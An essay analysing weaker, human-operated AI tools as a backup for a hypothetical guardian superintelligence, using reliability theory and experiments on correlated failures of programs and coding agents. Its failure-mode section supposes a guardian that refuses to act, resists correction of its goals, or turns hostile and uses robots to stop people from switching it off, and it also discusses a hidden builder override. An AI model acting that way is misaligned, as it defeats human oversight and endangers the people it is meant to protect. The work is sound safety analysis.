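# Weaker AI tools under human control as a backup for a failed guardian superintelligence

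## What the fallback layer is and which failures it is meant for

A guardian superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system, far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, whose job is to protect humanity from threats such as engineered pandemics, new weapons, asteroid impacts and other AI systems. Its advocates mostly doubt that people can do this job themselves. A fallback layer is a backup in case the guardian fails. Its main components are fallback tools, which are less capable AI systems that people build separately from the guardian, operate themselves and keep ready. The layer also includes the trained staff, computers, data and procedures needed to use those tools.

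A hospital's diesel generator works on the same principle. It is much weaker than the electricity grid, but it has its own fuel, staff can start it, and it keeps the operating theatres lit until grid power returns. It is far from obvious that a similar backup could work for a guardian superintelligence. The generator meets the same sort of demand that the grid did, but some of the threats a guardian holds off may be beyond any weaker system.

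Nobody has built a guardian or seen one fail, so every claim about a backup for it is hypothetical. The evidence is indirect and comes in four kinds. The reasoning of reliability theory, the mathematics of how systems with several parts fail, applies to a guardian and its backup, but the theory provides no figures for AI. Experiments on today's models can show whether separately built systems make the same mistakes and whether a weaker one can check a stronger one, though two current models are surely much closer in ability than a guardian and its backup would be. Nuclear plants, aircraft and similar machinery have long records of how backups succeed and fail, but none of those machines was more intelligent than its operators. The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 show how organisations cope with misbehaving AI systems, but on a scale far below catastrophe.

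### One system in charge of everything

The case for a guardian usually starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that some level of technology makes the destruction of civilisation almost certain unless the world adopts unprecedented preventive measures and global governance. Nobody can learn from extinction by trial and error, so advocates of a guardian conclude that someone has to foresee every such danger and remove it beforehand. That means predicting dangers, developing defences before the dangerous technology arrives, monitoring the whole world continuously, and having enough power to act on what the monitoring finds. Advocates think people are too slow and limited to do this. A superintelligent AI might manage it if it reliably acts on human intentions (researchers call ensuring this the alignment problem) and some international body has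 the authority to instruct it.

The AI researcher Goertzel (2011) gave an older, more concrete sketch in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* He imagined a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above them as they are above apes, that would connect to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. Its fixed goals would include strong inhibitions against changing those goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or taking any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. They would also include a mandate to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technology, that small groups can do more and more damage with less and less money and skill, and that people are losing the ability to keep watch. He also thinks such a nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence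 that stays friendly while it rewrites itself.

Goertzel's machine is weaker than the guardian of later proposals, and he intends it as a stopgap while people decide what kind of superintelligence they want. His journal paper on the same idea, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a nanny that would permanently prevent runaway machine intelligence. A backup for the permanent version would have to stay usable indefinitely.

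Either version puts a great deal in one place. How much is easiest to see with a scheme from research on extinction risk. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide humanity's protection into prevention, which keeps a catastrophe from starting, response, which keeps it from becoming global, and resilience, which keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. For any given risk, the probability of extinction is

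p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention, g the probability that it then gets past response, and e the probability that it then gets past resilience. "Defence in depth" is their name, borrowed from older usage, for spending on all of these layers so that one layer's failure is not the failure of the whole.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each layer lets through one risk in ten, so that one risk in a thousand ends in extinction. If a guardian takes over all of this work and its failure opens every layer at once, g and e rise to nearly 1. The guardian can then fail on no more than about one risk in a thousand if it is to match the older arrangement. It might do far better, as its advocates believe, but all of the protection would depend on a failure rate that nobody can measure in advance. The guardian would be what engineers call a single point of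 failure. It would also concentrate more power and control than any system in history. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that in systems designed to concentrate either one, such as nuclear command, small disturbances tend to become large ones in a single step.

The design could also weaken the alternatives to it. In the strongest form of the proposal, the guardian caps the intelligence of all other AI systems, and of people, so that it stays overwhelmingly more powerful than everything else. Goertzel's list of goals includes a milder rule that the nanny must prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. A good fallback tool might well violate either rule. Anyone who wants both a guardian and a backup would therefore have to write an exemption for the backup into the guardian's instructions before switching the guardian on.

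### Weaker, separate and in human hands

A fallback tool is an AI tool that is less capable than the guardian, built separately from it, and operated by people. Each of these conditions draws on earlier work, although its writers were not considering a backup for a guardian.

The backup is meant to be weak because a second guardian superintelligence would raise the alignment problem again. It would cover more failures, but people unable to trust the first would have little reason to trust the second. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) locates the danger in the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He uses the term "Tool AI" for systems that avoid that combination and stay under human control. The Go-playing program AlphaGo, for instance, was highly capable but narrow. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful but need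 much more careful management. He does not call even the simpler ones safe, since a simple tool such as a chainsaw can still be dangerous. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he judges that tools about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025 are "probably manageable", given will and coordination.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a different kind of limit. It presents advanced AI as a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. Drexler often uses translation as an example, where the task ends once the service has translated the text. Seizing resources or resisting shutdown would not help such a service do its task, however much it has learned about the world. But Drexler expects these services to become superintelligent at their tasks, so a bounded service is not necessarily weak. A fallback tool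 could be superhuman at finding software flaws and still count as less capable than the guardian, because the comparison covers everything each can do.

The requirement to build the tools separately from the guardian follows from defence in depth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to make sure that the catastrophe cannot disable the planned response. For example, a plan for a power cut should not be stored on a computer. Tools that run in the guardian's data centres or depend on its forecasts would break the same rule. The cheapest backup, an earlier version of the guardian kept in storage, would break it too. It would be weaker, and people could operate it, but it would probably share much of its training and some of its flaws with its successor. Drexler is more optimistic about diversity. He argues that developers at any level of technology can produce diverse systems, train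 them on different data and set some to check others, under conditions that make collusion between them fragile. Experiments can test whether different builders in fact make different mistakes.

In *Engineering the future*, "meaningful human control" means that people stay closely involved in what the system does and make the important decisions, and that guarantees limit what the system can do when it acts by itself. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a numerical probability for some event, together with a reason to believe that number, as in the safety cases that other industries publish. He hopes for mathematical proofs of properties such as "a person can shut this down", but admits that current methods can prove only simple properties of short programs.

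Drexler also argues that people can more easily keep control of strategic decisions than tactical ones. Speed often decides the outcome in tactical matters, so the pressure to let machines act is strong. In strategy the stakes are higher and speed matters less, and people can evaluate advice before they follow it. This division seems sensible for a fallback layer during a slow emergency, but in a fast one people may have to rely mostly on strategic choices they made beforehand.

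Drexler and Aguirre would both rather have no guardian. Drexler doubts that anyone could define human values in a way that others would generally accept, build a system that the world would trust to act on them, or take control of the world without provoking powerful states into striking first. He prefers AI security services that developers prepare early, by testing simulated attackers against simulated defenders and then deploying the winning defences with a wide margin of resources. Aguirre wants governments to prevent the building of superintelligence for now, but he leaves room for "wise and powerful benefactors" later, once science and institutions are ready. In his plan, tools under human control are the main defence, whereas a fallback layer would use similar tools only as a backup for a guardian that he thinks nobody should build yet.

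A fallback layer does not quite fit the scheme of prevention, response and resilience. Those layers act at successive stages of a threat's growth, whereas a fallback layer redoes the guardian's work at whichever stage the guardian failed.

### Five ways for a guardian to fail

There is no established list of the ways a guardian could fail. Goertzel's replies to his critics touch on several, and five provisional types cover most of the failures people worry about.

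In an outage, the guardian stops working or its operators withdraw it for a reason unrelated to the current threat. For example, a fault might take its data centres offline in the same month that a new virus begins to spread.

A guardian that refuses to help is still running and able to stop the threat, but it doesn't act. Suppose only a forced quarantine would contain an outbreak, and most people oppose one. A guardian with Goertzel's inhibition against unpopular actions would then do nothing, as its designers specified.

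A missed threat is one that is too hard for the guardian to handle even though it is running, such as a weapon that a secret laboratory finishes without the surveillance detecting it. One of Goertzel's critics asked how a nanny would recognise a new technology smarter than itself. He replied that it would supervise human inventors as a bright person might supervise a room full of chimpanzees. That is a fair answer about human inventors, but it applies less well to a rival AI of similar strength that has escaped notice, or to an asteroid that arrives too soon to deflect. An attack that disables the guardian before striking also counts as a missed threat, because the attacker is both the cause of the breakdown and the threat.

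Mistaken judgement means that the guardian acts on a wrong reading of the facts or of its instructions. For example, it might mistake vaccine research for weapons development and close the laboratories. Goertzel calls this a tough problem without a perfect solution. As a safeguard, he proposes giving the guardian the further goal of staying open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals, but he concedes that it might misread that goal too.

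The last type is hostility, in which the guardian works against people, for example by using its robots to stop anyone who could switch it off. Goertzel thinks a well-designed guardian is unlikely to become hostile on its own, because greed and the corruption of power belong to human psychology, not to intelligence in general. But its builders could turn it against most of humanity by hiding an override that makes it obey them alone. Goertzel grants that this could happen and hopes that an open, international project would make it less likely.

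How much weight to give the last two types, mistaken judgement and hostility, depends on how hard it is to build a safe guardian, which is disputed. According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems that stand in the way of a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, anyone who builds a guardian early, as a shortcut, will have left many of those problems unsolved. These two failures would then be among the more likely ones, and weaker tools can do the least about them.

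| Failure | What the guardian is doing | What remains for people and their tools |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Nothing | Meet whatever threats arise until it returns |
| Refusal to help | Running, but not acting on this threat | Counter the threat alone, without drawing its opposition |
| Missed threat | Trying and failing | Help where the tools have a strength that it lacks; otherwise limit the damage |
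| Mistaken judgement | Acting wrongly | Find the error by an independent check, press for a correction, repair the harm |
| Hostility | Acting against people | Very little beyond measures already in place, since the opponent is the stronger system |

An outage is the easiest case for the tools because it implies nothing about how hard the next threat will be. A missed threat is the hardest, because it has already beaten a stronger system. Refusal can fall anywhere between the two. An outbreak that the guardian ignores on principle may be ordinary, in which case the only question is whether the guardian will let the tools work.

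### Replacing the guardian or holding out

A fallback layer could replace the guardian permanently or protect people until engineers repair it. Permanent replacement requires far more reliable tools. Suppose, for illustration, that one serious threat arises each year and that the tools have an independent 90% chance of stopping each one. The probability that they stop every threat is 90% over a one-year repair, about 35% over ten years, and less than one in a billion over the 200 years of Goertzel's mandate. To have a 90% chance of stopping every threat for 200 years, the tools could fail on no more than about one threat in 1,900, and there would be little reason to have a guardian if people had tools that reliable.

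That last point leads to an obvious objection to the whole idea. The case for a guardian assumes that people cannot do the job. If that is true, people with weaker tools cannot do it either, and the backup is worthless. If it is false, the guardian is an unnecessary danger, which is roughly Aguirre's position. The objection seems to me sound against a backup meant to replace the guardian, though its second half is a little too strong.

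The claim about human limits does not rule out using weaker AI tools to hold out for a few months after the guardian fails, because that claim is about removing every danger permanently and in advance. Holding out requires much less. The gap must be short, and the tools must be able to handle a fair share of the threats that arise during it.

The formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggests that even with extinction at stake, tools that stop only a fair share of threats can be valuable. Halving any one factor halves the probability of extinction, so tools that stop half of what gets past the guardian reduce the risk as much as a guardian that lets half as much past. But the researchers caution that a probability close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a small one. The tools may well be that likely to fail against threats that have already beaten a guardian, so money might do more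 good in shelters and food stores, or in the guardian itself.

Holding out also assumes that the guardian will be repaired. That is reasonable after an outage, but after a mistaken judgement it depends on whether the guardian accepts correction. A strong inhibition against changing its goals protects it from tampering but also makes its errors harder to correct. Goertzel replied only "Oops" when a critic asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

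Drexler describes a technique in which developers keep copies of a system's precursors, so that they can go back to a point before the trouble began and rerun the development with different data, objectives or limits on resources. He devised it for another purpose, but it could also help if a guardian failed. Developers would have to store the precursors where the guardian could not reach them, and keep the computers and specialists needed to start again. Redevelopment might take years, and the fallback tools would have to last until it was finished.

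## How much protection a weaker second layer adds

The simplest estimate of what a second layer adds uses the product rule. If two layers fail independently, the probability that both fail on the same demand is the product of their separate failure probabilities. A demand is any occasion on which a protective system has to act, such as the appearance of a new virus. Two layers that each fail once in a hundred demands would fail together once in ten thousand. By this rule even a poor backup would help a lot, because tools that fail on one demand in five would still handle 80% of the demands on which the guardian fails.

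The rule holds only if the tools do as well on the demands the guardian failed on as on demands in general. The extinction formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoids this assumption because each factor is a probability given that the earlier layers have failed. But anyone who tests the tools on ordinary demands and puts the result into the formula makes the assumption again. It is probably wrong for a guardian and a weaker backup. Reliability theorists worked out why in the 1980s, when engineers hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program.

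### Difficulty functions

The central idea, from Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), is that some demands are harder than others for nearly everyone. For each demand x, the difficulty functions a(x) and b(x) give the probabilities that the first and second systems, respectively, fail on it. In the original model, a(x) is the proportion of programs that would fail on x, out of all those programmers might write to the same specification.

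Suppose the builders work separately, so that for a given demand the failure of one system says nothing further about the other. Then both fail on x with probability a(x) × b(x). Nobody knows which demand will come next, so the overall probability is an average over all demands, weighted by how often each occurs. Writing E for that average,

P(both fail) = E[a × b] = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The last term is the covariance, defined as the average of (a(x) − E[a]) × (b(x) − E[b]). Multiplying out the brackets gives E[a × b] − E[a] × E[b], which proves the second equality. The product rule keeps only the first term, so its error is the covariance. This error is positive when demands that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other. In that case, the guardian's failure is evidence that the threat was hard, which means the tools are more likely to fail too.

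Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the condition is chosen at random and both coins are tossed, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26% of cases instead of 25%. The gap is small here, but it can be proportionally much larger when failures are rare. In one of their hypothetical cases, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000. By the product rule, five programs voting by majority would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. When some inputs are harder than others, it takes 17 programs to reach that rate.

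In their model both programs come from the same population, so a and b are the same function and the covariance is its variance. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every demand is equally hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the two programs to come from different development methods, each with its own difficulty function. The covariance can then be negative, and in theory the pair can do better than independent systems. The product rule also holds if either function is constant, because the two systems then fail independently, however much the other function varies. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) use this result in *The impact of ‘difficulty’ variation on the probability of coincident failure*, a study of reactor protection.

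So the tools would have to be equally good against every threat, or good against the threats the guardian handles badly. Neither seems likely if the tools are mostly weaker versions of the same kind of system, although experiments would have to measure how often separately built AI models err together. The equation also describes an average over the pairs of programs that people might have built. A particular pair can do much better than that average, and Eckhardt and Lee point out that the two programs might even fail on entirely different inputs. But with one guardian and one backup, nobody would know in advance whether they had such a pair.

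### An invented example

Suppose that 99% of demands are routine threats and 1% are extreme ones. The guardian misses 0.01% of routine threats and 5% of extreme ones. The tools fail on 20% of the routine threats and 95% of the extreme ones. These four failure rates are invented.

| | Routine | Extreme | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Guardian misses | 99 | 500 | 599 |
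| Tools would fail, if they faced every demand | 198,000 | 9,500 | 207,500 |
| Both fail | 19.8 | 475 | 494.8 |

The tools catch 104 of the guardian's 599 misses, or about 17%. The product rule predicts 79%, because the tools handle about that share of all demands. In the equation, E[a] is 0.000599 and E[b] is 0.2075. Their product is about 0.000124, and the covariance is about 0.000371, three times as large.

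The tools stop only 17% of the threats that get past the guardian because 83% of those threats are extreme, even though extreme threats make up just 1% of all demands. The tools' respectable average comes from routine threats, nearly all of which the guardian would have stopped anyway. This suggests spending money on improving the tools against extreme threats. Raising their success on those from 5% to 25% would double the share they stop to 34%, whereas making them flawless on routine threats would raise it only to 21%.

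Real planners would not have figures like these. They might be able to test the tools against each class of threat, but at best they would know the guardian's overall miss rate. There was a similar gap in the reactor that Bishop and colleagues studied. Engineers had estimated how often the hardware would fail on each of fewer than 20 types of demand, but they had only an overall figure for the software. To find the worst case, Bishop and colleagues assign as many of the software's failures as possible to the type of demand on which the hardware is weakest, then to the next weakest, until none are left. Here, the same method puts all 599 of the guardian's misses among the extreme threats, where the tools succeed 5% of the time. Planners who knew only the guardian's average could therefore count on the tools to succeed against only 5% of the threats it missed.

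### Adding outages

A weaker second layer adds much more protection when the guardian can also fail through outages. Suppose an outage coincides with 2,000 in a million demands. A threat counts as missed only if it gets past a running guardian, so no failure is counted twice. The guardian then fails 2,599 times in a million demands.

An outage is equally likely whatever the threat, so its difficulty function is constant and the product rule holds here. During an outage, the tools face the ordinary mix of threats and stop 79% of them. But if the cause of the outage also disables the tools, they stop none. The next table compares these two possibilities with an equally powerful second guardian that has the same miss rates as the first on each class of threat.

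| Backup | Outages not covered | Missed threats not covered | Total | Share of the guardian's failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 599 | 2,599 | 0% |
| Tools with no shared outages | 415 | 495 | 910 | 65% |
| Tools that share every cause of outage | 2,000 | 495 | 2,495 | 4% |
| Second guardian that shares every cause of outage | 2,000 | 25 | 2,025 | 22% |
| Second guardian with separate outages of its own | 5 | 26 | 31 | 99% |

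The 415 in the second row is 2,000 × 0.2075. The 25 in the fourth row comes from squaring the guardian's miss rates, which gives 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 plus a negligible 990,000 × 0.0001². In the last row, the second guardian also fails in about 5 of the 2,000 outages (2,000 × 0.002599). The 26 is the 25 joint misses plus about one case in which the first guardian misses a threat while the second is down.

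Keeping the tools separate from the guardian matters much more than making them stronger. If they share its outages, the proportion of failures they catch falls from 65% to 4%. The ways they might come to depend on the same power, networks or suppliers therefore deserve at least as much attention as their ability. The estimate for separate tools also changes fairly little with how well they catch threats the guardian misses, which is uncertain. If they catch only 5% of those threats, the worst case, they still catch 62% of all failures.

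The estimate is much more sensitive to the ratio of outages to missed threats. Outages here are more than three times as common as missed threats, and nobody knows whether that would be true of a guardian superintelligence. If its builders made outages ten times rarer, the tools' share would fall to 33%, although there would then be far fewer failures in total. An enemy who waited for an outage before attacking would also invalidate the estimate, because the tools would no longer face an ordinary mix of threats.

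These figures cover only outages and missed threats, and leave out refusal to help, mistaken judgement and hostility.

### Several guardians that watch one another

An alternative to a weaker backup is to build several guardians of similar power, in separate organisations, and have them watch one another. This follows the separation of powers in government, which avoids relying on the virtue of a single ruler. Supporters argue that no guardian then has to be perfectly safe, as long as the guardians' failures are not perfectly correlated.

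That condition is too weak. The second guardian in the fourth row of the table easily meets it, catching 96% of the threats that the first one misses, but it catches only 22% of all failures because the two fail together. Much weaker tools with their own power and computers catch three times as many. Two guardians that are separate in every respect, shown in the last row, do best by a wide margin. If builders could make such a pair and trust both, these numbers would give little reason to settle for weak tools.

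The 96% figure is generous because it assumes that an extreme threat defeats a guardian only one time in twenty, so a second attempt by a different guardian will usually succeed. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a less favourable toy example, in which the hardest demands defeat 60% or 70% of the programs a team might write. A single program fails on 0.58% of demands and a pair on 0.37%, so the second program catches only about 36% of the first one's failures. If the two programs failed independently, the pair would fail on about 0.003%. Several guardians might help as little as this if the worst threats defeat nearly any guardian.

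If any guardian may act alone when the others disagree, fewer threats get through, but each guardian adds its own chance of acting when it should not, for instance by shutting down another guardian that has done nothing wrong. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses this trade-off for ordinary safety systems. Its formula for total risk multiplies the harm from failing to act by the rate at which situations that require action arise, but does not multiply the harm from needless action by that rate. Threats to civilisation are presumably rare, so a standby system with great powers would spend almost all its time in situations where the only possible mistake is to use them. The same is true of fallback tools, though they could do less damage.

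Requiring a majority reduces false alarms, but it can also make errors more likely. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting improves on a single program, on average, if no input would cause more than half of the programs that people might write to fail. On an input that would, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. If 60% of possible guardians would be fooled by some harmless-looking plan, a single guardian is wrong 60% of the time, a panel of three about 65%, and a panel of five about 68%. A very large panel would almost certainly be wrong. As supporters of mutual monitoring point out, a catastrophe would need most of the guardians to go wrong at once, but that could happen without any conspiracy if they learned from much the same data and use much the same reasoning.

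### A simple backup that may be perfect

This arithmetic applies to backups that are sure to have flaws. Littlewood and Rushby found a way to do without the covariance when a backup is simple enough that it may have none. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that the software has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so its design might have no faults, and assessors could try to estimate the probability that it has none.

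Call the complex system A and the simple one B. "Perfect" means that B will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however many demands it meets. The result is

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The pair fails only when A and B both fail, and a perfect B never fails, so the pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. B's imperfection is a property of B as a whole, settled before the demand arrives, so it gives no information about whether this demand will defeat A. The two events are therefore independent once their probabilities are known, and multiplying those probabilities gives an upper bound on the probability that the pair fails. The bound is not an exact value because the proof assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, although it would still handle many demands.

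The calculation doesn't need to account for how hard each demand is, because a perfect system never fails. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the pair fails at most once in 100,000 demands. We can calculate this bound without estimating a covariance or finding out how B would perform on the demands that A gets wrong.

This theorem doesn't help when the second layer is a language model. Developers find failures in every such model, and Littlewood and Rushby note that a single failure in final testing destroys the claim of perfection, so the builders must replace the whole channel. The probability that the model is imperfect is therefore 1 or negligibly less, and the bound shows only that the guardian and tools together fail no more often than the guardian alone. Imperfect tools can still be useful, and those in the invented example catch 65% of the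 guardian's failures if they share none of its outages. But supporting that figure requires evidence of how the tools perform on the right threats, and the theorem doesn't remove that requirement.

Small verified programs are more promising. One example is a circuit that cuts the power to a dangerous machine whenever an operator lets go of a switch. Engineers can state in a sentence what it must do, and they may be able to prove that it does so. Littlewood and Rushby think that assessors of thoroughly analysed software could credibly put its probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. They also warn that a program proven to meet its specification may still be imperfect, because the specification may be wrong. Most of a guardian's work can't be specified precisely enough for such a proof. Nobody can write down what it would take to stop every engineered pandemic, for example,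 so no program could be provably perfect at it. At most, a fallback layer could include a few simple devices like the power cutoff, each guarding one narrow function.

Perfection is also difficult to support by testing. A long run without failures is what one would expect from a perfect program, but also from a program that fails once in ten million demands. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, observe that under their most cautious assumptions even an endless series of successful tests adds nothing to an assessor's confidence in perfection. They therefore relax the requirement. A system is "quasi-perfect" if its probability of failure is below some tiny number ε. For a reactor that expects about 100 demands in its lifetime, they suggest an ε of about 1 in 10,000, which gives a 99% chance that the system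 never fails in service. The bound becomes

P(both fail) ≤ ε × (1 − q) + P(A fails) × q

where q is the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. The second term is the old bound, and the first allows for the rare failures of a quasi-perfect B. Tests now count for something. In one illustration that starts from a strong belief in B, the upper limit on q falls from 10% to about 5% after 1,000 tests without a failure, and to 2.5% after 100,000.

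Even the relaxed version doesn't show that a weak general-purpose tool adds protection. The new bound is lower than A's own failure rate only if ε is also lower than that rate, so the backup would have to be more reliable than the guardian at the job in question, though not at other jobs. A narrow device might well be that reliable, but tools that fail on a fifth of routine threats fall far short.

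### When the same doubt covers both numbers

The calculations so far treat the failure rates as known, but in practice someone has to estimate them. Suppose an assessor sees A fail a test and begins to suspect that the engineers misunderstood what the system was for. The assessor should then expect B to fail more often too, since the same people may have written its requirements. The proof still holds for any given pair of failure probabilities, but the assessor's beliefs about the two are correlated, so averaging over those beliefs adds another covariance.

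Littlewood and Rushby combine all such worries into a single number, C, the probability that some common fault makes A certain to fail and B certain to be imperfect. The bound is then C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect), where both probabilities are estimated on the assumption that no such fault exists. With the earlier figures of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and a C of 1 in 100,000, the bound is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. Improving A and B soon stops helping much. If A's probability of failure and B's probability of imperfection were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C. British nuclear regulators recommend against claiming a probability below 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults, however good the evidence looks.

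An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 shows how such a fault can get past a separate monitor. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The computer controlling fuel transfers between tanks calculated the right commands but could not send them. A separate device detected the low fuel level and raised a warning. The aircraft's warning computer suppressed it because it was programmed to accept warnings from that device only if both fuel computers had failed, and one still counted as healthy. Littlewood and Rushby regard the incident as essentially a common-cause failure, because one mistaken definition of "healthy" defeated both the fuel system and its monitor. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

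For a guardian and its backup, C would have to cover every mistaken idea their builders share about what counts as a threat or what people want protected. There is no obvious way to argue that C is as small as 1 in 100,000. An assessor who put C at 1% could not use this method to claim that the whole arrangement fails less than 1% of the time, however many verified devices it contained.

Some later methods don't require the assessor to say how the two beliefs are related. One, which Littlewood and Rushby sum up as "multiply the claims and add the doubts", uses confidence levels. Someone who is 95% confident that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that B's chance of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, can be 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million. But if the remaining 15% of doubt proves justified, the pair could fail at almost any rate. Zhao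 and colleagues work through a case in which the assessor is 95% confident of very good figures for both channels. Under the worst assumptions the remaining doubt allows, the average probability of failure is about 5%. It drops to about 5 in a million if the assessor is also certain that A fails no more than once in 1,000 demands and that B's chance of falling short of quasi-perfection is at most 10%. An assessor may have grounds for such certainty about a reactor, but it's hard to imagine what they would be for a guardian.

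In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012) ask assessors to state how much they doubt that the channels are at least as good as independent. Engineers are sometimes tempted to multiply pessimistic failure rates for each channel instead, hoping the pessimism will make up for any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo met this argument among people licensing a real protection system, and they criticise it for trading off two quite different things without measuring either. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor's doubt is 10%, the cautious estimate for the pair is about 1 failure in 10,000 demands, a hundred times worse than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. For a guardian and weaker tools of the same general kind, the doubt should be close to 100%, which makes the estimate about the same as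 the failure rate of the guardian alone.

A record of successful operation can lower the estimated chance of failure. In the same example, 2,000 demands without a failure of the pair bring it down to about 2 in 100,000. To support a stricter claim of one failure in a million, with channels that fail once in 10,000 and once in 1,000 demands, an assessor with 10% doubt needs a record of 43,667 demands, and one with 1% doubt needs 1,055. Reactor engineers can simulate that many demands because they know roughly what a reactor's emergencies look like. Simulated catastrophes for a guardian and its backup would be as useful only if they occurred in the same proportions as real ones and the testers could tell which responses would have worked.

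## Whether separately built AI models fail separately

How much a weaker backup adds depends on the covariance, the tendency of two systems to fail on the same demands. Researchers have measured this for ordinary programs since the 1980s and, more recently, for language models. Separately built systems fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, but a second system of similar ability still catches many of the first one's errors. No guardian superintelligence exists to test, so applying these results to one with a much weaker backup requires extrapolation.

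### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, N separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions together and uses the output that most of them agree on. Early advocates expected the versions to make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for the part of an anti-missile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the task, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

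Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But as many as eight programs failed on the same input, which would be practically impossible if programs this reliable failed independently. They may have failed together because the students struggled with the same parts of the problem. When Knight and Leveson asked in a questionnaire which parts had caused the most difficulty, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

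Critics, mainly the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and his former students, blamed the result on casual development methods. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that a NASA group had since reached the same conclusion with 20 programs, using a method close to the one the critics favoured. They also said that many of the shared failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Engineers therefore have to run two systems on the same inputs to learn how often they will fail together, because checking whether they contain the same mistakes won't show it.

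Majority voting still removed most of the failures. The average program failed about 700 times in a million inputs, and the average team of three, deciding by majority, failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, a team would have failed no more than about 1.5 times, since 3 × 0.0007² is roughly 1.5 in a million. Assuming independence would therefore have underestimated the team's failure rate by a factor of more than 20.

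### The same program from coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with coding agents, which are language models running inside software that lets them write, run and correct code. They gave the original specification to 23 models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then tested those 48 on a million random inputs.

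At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the overlap came from one geometric check in the specification, which tests whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them when they form a long, flat triangle. The same error appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several different agents.

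Ron and colleagues report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible teams of three never failed in a vote, so the other 5,452 failed at least once. That is exactly the number one would get if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others shared a further ten. If one of those 18 is the main system and it meets one of the 419 inputs, a backup chosen at random from the other 47 programs would also fail with probability 17/47, or 36%, although the average program fails on only 0.04% of all inputs. The backup would succeed in the other 64% of cases, which is a respectable result, but nobody could have predicted it from the average failure rate.

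Ron and colleagues emphasise the benefit of voting, and call their results the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a team of three. The drop is real but slightly overstates the benefit, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, by my calculation, the average would fall only from about 173 to about 123. Voting is good at overruling one bad program, but it doesn't help when two of the three programs make the same mistake, and the worst teams failed on all 419 of the shared inputs.

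Acceptance testing didn't help much either. A fault that affects 419 inputs in a million will get through 200 random tests about 92% of the time. People who test fallback tools on a modest sample of ordinary threats would have the same problem, and the faults they missed could be the ones the tools share with the guardian.

The experiment covers one specification, with one program from each combination of agent, model and language. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 224 programming contest problems. Twelve language models wrote solutions in five programming languages, and the researchers discarded any that failed three basic tests. For the average problem, about 66% of pairs of the remaining solutions failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain.

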